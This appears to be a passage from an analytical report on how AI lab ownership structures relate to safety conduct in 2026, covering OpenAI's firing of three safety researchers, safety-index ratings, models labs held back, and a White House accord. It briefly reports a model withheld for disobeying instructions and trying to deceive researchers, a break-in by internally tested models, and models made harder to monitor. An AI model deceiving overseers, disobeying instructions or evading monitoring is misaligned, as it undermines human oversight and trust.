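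Some of the employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the labs to stop training new models. They also debated whether the labs should keep their strongest models for internal use. That would spare the public some dangers, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

Researchers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us." It said it had delayed training a recent model while it improved security.

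The report relies on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the two companies. That is a lot for a news story but very few compared with the thousands of people who work at those companies, and no survey shows how common these doubts are. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

Still, the timing makes the Anthropic sources more believable. The company's shares had begun trading five days earlier, and most employees couldn't sell theirs yet. News that the company couldn't safely release its best model was likely to hurt the price. So any Anthropic stockholders among the sources were speaking against their financial interest, although anonymously.

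### The October firings

OpenAI fired three safety employees around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) notes that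 it didn't disclose the specific reasons.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs. They also denied leaking information for a September article about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had hurt their efforts to get the labs to agree on limits for such models. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders and had checked with his managers. Wang had received access to the executive's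 email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Both sides could be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators while Korbak was working with those investigators, so he could have broken a rule in good faith. A lab also has good reasons to protect information about how its models work, since a leak can help competitors or hackers. But an employer can enforce its rules more strictly against people it wants to get rid of. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have fired anyone else for the same thing.

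The law probably doesn't protect the fired employees as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that California protects employees who report problems to the government or within their company, but not those who tell private organizations or the press. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected. Congressman Greg Casar called OpenAI's decision "outrageous" and promised to demand an explanation.

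The 2024 reforms don't remove the financial threat of being fired. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested stock, but an employee who loses her job normally loses everything that hasn't vested. For the imaginary researcher after 18 months, that would be $7.5 million, more than the old exit terms put at risk. The amount of stock that Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost isn't public. Their former colleagues could become more careful about what they say even without knowing the amount, and according to the letter, some were already afraid to speak.

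Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep letting outside assessors in, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. None of the three bodies is publicly known to have replied, though they may have done so privately. METR was still on OpenAI's list of outside assessors in November, so the firings didn't end that relationship, although Korbak and colleagues had feared they might.

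The SSC had good reason to look into the firings. If employees who talk to outside evaluators lose their jobs, the committee may have more trouble learning of the next dangerous model. But it isn't public whether the committee reviewed the firings or knew of them beforehand.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Shares probably keep some worried employees quiet, but nobody can say how many, because the public hears only from those who speak out. If five of a lab's 100 worried employees speak out, shares may have silenced most of the other 95. Or they may have silenced none of them, because the 95 prefer to argue with their managers in private or think they can do more good by keeping their jobs.

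The five may also be unusual. Coxon had no Anthropic stock yet, and Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of what his family owned. Their courage is weak evidence of how a colleague with children, a mortgage and $7.5 million left to vest would act. The response to OpenAI's old exit terms is better evidence because the terms applied to departing employees in general and most people accepted them, although some may have had no wish to criticize the company anyway.

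Employees who press for speed leave even less of a record. A researcher who wants an earlier launch can argue for it in an ordinary meeting and has no reason to write an open letter. The closest thing to a public example is the 2023 staff letter that brought Altman back while a tender offer was pending, though loyalty may have motivated the signers as much as money.

The lockup on Anthropic shares ends in about May 2027 for most holders other than the founders, which will provide a partial test. If many safety researchers then sell their shares, resign and criticize the company, owning the shares had probably kept them from leaving and speaking out sooner. If they stay, it will be harder to tell whether they are content or are waiting for the rest of their stock to vest.

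## Across companies, do structure and conduct go together?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the five labs with a mission guardian of any kind, and they also get the best safety ratings. This is weak evidence that structure makes labs more careful, because the best-known rating counts structure itself toward the score, and Google DeepMind, which has no guardian, scores almost as well as OpenAI. Individual decisions support the idea even less. Labs held back or withdrew several models in 2026, and there is no public sign that a board, committee or trust made any of those decisions.

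### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also published the 2023 letter in which signatories including Musk asked labs to pause training.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a lab pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They used public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score between 0 (an F) and 4.3 (an A+).

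The table shows the five labs' July 2026 results, including the two areas closest to conduct. Risk assessment covers tests the labs have run, and current harms covers how their released models behave.

| Lab | Structure | Overall score | Governance | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC; a trust elects most directors | 2.66 | B | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | PBC; a nonprofit appoints the directors | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
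| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of a listed company | 2.01 | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | Listed company under its founder's control | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, under Musk's control | 0.65 | F | D- | F |

The ranking matches governance structure. The two labs with guardians come first, then the one with a parent company, then the two that a single founder controls. But no company did well, with Anthropic getting a C+ overall and none getting more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

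### Credit for structure

A company's legal structure is one of the four indicators in the governance grade. The institute told its experts that unusual structures can "override short-term financial pressures," which is the claim in dispute. Because the index is built on the assumption that a trust makes a lab safer, it can't be used as evidence for it.

The companies rank in the same order if we leave out governance, so this circularity doesn't explain the whole ranking. On the usual scale, where a B is 3 and a C is 2, the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

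But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears. The two labs have the same grades for risk assessment and current harms. OpenAI does slightly better on its safety framework, its plans for existential safety and its governance. So the index offers very little evidence that a nonprofit parent has made OpenAI behave more safely than an ordinary subsidiary.

The other three governance indicators, which are about whistleblowers, don't follow structure closely either. The institute scored the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy out of ten. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google hasn't published its full policy but described it in the survey. Some experts thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had treated critics worse than their policies promised.

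The overall scores also depend on how the experts weighed different kinds of harm. They criticized Anthropic over a reported link between its models and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike reportedly killed about 120 children, and Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, helped by good benchmark results and its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Experts who gave more weight to military use might have ranked it lower.

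### Grading published promises

The index combines documents with other evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded only the documents. They compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with established practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. On governance alone, the median was 20%, and a company that matched the best scores would have reached 75%.

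That gap matters because a company doesn't need an unusual owner to adopt most of these practices. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company had a senior executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75%, three other companies scored 25%, and most scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, in which a company's own staff check whether it follows its rules. Meta or SpaceX could appoint a risk officer and an internal auditor without any change in ownership.

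A good framework score shows that a company wrote good promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that companies may not follow their own documents. A lab that tested its models carefully but published little would score badly. Companies can also change their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote the policy that had earned it 34% and dropped its promise to pause.

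The Future of Life Institute can't check most of what companies tell it, and it often can't distinguish a lab with poor safety practices from one that says little about its practices. Its evidence also ends on June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report.

Still, the institute noted in its report that OpenAI had finished outside testing only "after some period of broad internal use," and recommended that OpenAI assess the dangers of using a model inside the company beforehand. This weakness soon mattered, because the Hugging Face break-in came from models that OpenAI was still testing internally. But the institute thought OpenAI had the best risk assessment of the nine companies, so a lab can evidently be ahead of its rivals on testing and still have a serious accident during a test.

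Ratings may also become somewhat less informative once labs learn how to score well, as may have happened with nursing homes' star ratings. An AI lab could improve its grade with little effort by publishing a longer framework.

### Few companies and many differences

Even a perfect match between structure and ratings could be luck. If the five labs were ranked at random, the two with guardians would take the top two places one time in ten.

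Adding the index's other four companies makes it less likely that the pattern is due to luck. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all have ordinary for-profit structures and scored below 0.9. Two companies chosen at random out of nine would take the top two places only one time in 36. But the comparison also becomes less fair, because three of the four are Chinese companies, which work under government rules and publish fewer voluntary promises than American labs. Three of the four also didn't answer the survey.

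Scores vary widely among the seven companies without guardians. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and Mistral scored 0.33, a gap about six times as large as OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind. Guardians can't explain this variation, so other factors must matter a great deal. Plausible ones include funding for safety research, pressure from regulators and willingness to publish.

The founders' beliefs are another possible explanation, since Anthropic's founders were cautious before their trust had any power. Google DeepMind helps separate beliefs from structure because its founders worried about safety early but didn't get the independence they wanted, so it has an ordinary structure. It scores much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, which suggests that founders' beliefs matter more than the structure they end up with.

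A founder's concern about AI doesn't guarantee a good score either. Musk has warned about AI for years and set up xAI as a benefit corporation, but xAI has the worst score of the five. Google DeepMind also has far more money than most of its rivals, which could explain its position just as well.

Changes in the rankings over time suggest that structure doesn't explain conduct. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Musk controlled xAI throughout. xAI may have fallen partly because it chose not to answer the survey this time, but Meta seems to have improved its testing and its safety framework without any change in who could overrule Zuckerberg.

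Labs with different structures have moved in the same direction on some issues. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. All four had also reversed earlier bans on military use, although Anthropic kept two limits on it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit parent didn't prevent either change.

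### Models that labs held back in 2026

Decisions about particular models are better evidence than ratings because a lab usually gives something up when it holds a model back. The table lists seven well-known cases from 2026 but leaves out pauses in training, such as OpenAI's after the Hugging Face break-in.

| When | What happened | Who decided | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI restricted Grok's image editing after releasing it | xAI, as governments investigated | Sexualized images of real people |
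| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations | Anthropic; it isn't public who within the company | Its hacking ability |
| April | Meta released Muse Spark but kept its weights private | Meta | Zuckerberg had said new safety concerns called for care about open models |
| June 12 to July 1 | Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | The US Commerce Department | National security |
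| June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners | OpenAI, at the US government's request | To let the government assess it |
| June to August | Google missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google | Weak coding, according to engineers |
| September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; it isn't public whether its safety committee took part | The model disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive researchers |

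The government was behind two of these decisions. The companies made the other five, most likely through their executives. No public evidence shows that a board, committee or trust made any of them.

This count may understate the guardians' influence. OpenAI's safety committee is known to have requested two delays, but nobody has publicly named the models, so either delay could have happened in 2026 without appearing here. A table like this also can't include a delay that happens before a lab announces a launch date, such as an extra month quietly spent on tests.

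Three of the seven cases don't show much caution. xAI acted only after Grok had done a lot of damage, Google seems to have been fixing an ordinary weakness in its product, and Meta had good business reasons to keep its weights private. The other four all involve Anthropic or OpenAI, so labs with guardians might seem more cautious.

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI had the most capable models. A lab has no reason to hold back a model for its hacking ability if the model isn't very good at hacking. In two of the four cases, the government chose which models to restrict, so those cases are evidence of the government's caution. To compare the labs' caution fairly, we would need to see what Google, Meta and xAI do with equally dangerous models.

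### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is probably the strongest evidence of a lab's caution among the seven. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in almost every major operating system and browser. According to the Future of Life Institute, it could also write programs to exploit them without human help, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

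Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Fortune (2026) describes the first group as a small set of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks. By June 2, Anthropic had added another 150 organizations. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

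Because of the restriction, Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, and much of the benefit went to people who weren't its customers. The restriction is therefore better evidence of concern for outsiders than Anthropic's decision to delay training until it could protect a model from theft. But Anthropic also had selfish reasons for the restriction. If criminals had used Claude to rob banks, the company would have faced lawsuits and angry regulators. Large companies around the world also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had the best model for finding flaws.

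The restriction is much harder to attribute to the trust. No public evidence shows that the trustees or their directors asked for it, and the founders had already held back a model in 2022 without them.

### The government's orders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have different structures, but they took similar public positions on President Trump's June 2 order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. All three called the policy an important step, according to Fortune.

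The review soon stopped being voluntary. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to that model and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1.

OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 to trusted partners only, because the government had asked for time to assess the model, and released it to the public 13 days later. In *AISN #77*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) compare this request with the earlier directive to Anthropic, which came from concern about the models' hacking abilities.

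These two cases have the clearest causes in the table. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so without the order, customers would have kept using it. The order would have had the same effect on a company with any other structure. OpenAI's case is slightly less clear because the company agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The Fable 5 case could also count against Anthropic's structure. Anthropic's management thought the model was ready, and as far as anyone knows, the board and the trust didn't stop the release. Within days, the government ordered the model withdrawn. But the government may have been wrong. It let the model return in less than three weeks, and it had already been fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's terms, which may have affected how it treated the company. The order shows that officials were worried, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic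 had been careless.

Government officials can stop a release immediately, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety, and a new administration can quickly change the policy. A company's trustees might not apply any consistent standard, but if they did, they could keep applying it for years.

### The White House Accord

The government has also tried to get labs to adopt similar internal checks. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't only about future systems that outthink humans.

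*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
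|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies with very different owners would then have some of the same checks. This wouldn't change much at OpenAI or Anthropic, which already have safety teams and board committees that deal with safety. It could change more at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

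A company could easily meet the commitments without becoming much safer. Stan points out that they set no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire an auditor in December and release several models before getting a report. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can decide how much oversight they get. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

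Each lab will also choose and presumably pay its own auditor. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply accounting standards that the companies didn't write. The institute's experts already worried that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made outside testers less independent. Illinois has passed a law that requires independent audits, which would at least make it harder for a lab to drop the audits when they become inconvenient.

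In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) argues that an internal safety team can't restrain a chief executive who can choose and remove its members. He compares such teams with the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and are protected from being fired for political reasons. The Federal Reserve also has its own income, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its budget.

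Caputo proposed similar protections for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The board would have to approve its members, who would be hard to remove, and a separate fund would pay for their work even if the company stopped growing. He accepts that this would slow decisions and use money that the lab could spend on useful products. OpenAI's chief executive still appoints the group. The accord's deadlines don't require any of these protections, so a company could meet the first one with a team that its chief executive could later dissolve.

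The board committee has a similar limit at founder-controlled labs. Even if its members have no job at the company and no other business with it, Musk can vote them out at SpaceX, as Zuckerberg can at Meta. If an auditor advised both Anthropic and SpaceX to delay a model, most of Anthropic's directors would answer to the trust for their response, while SpaceX's directors would answer to Musk.
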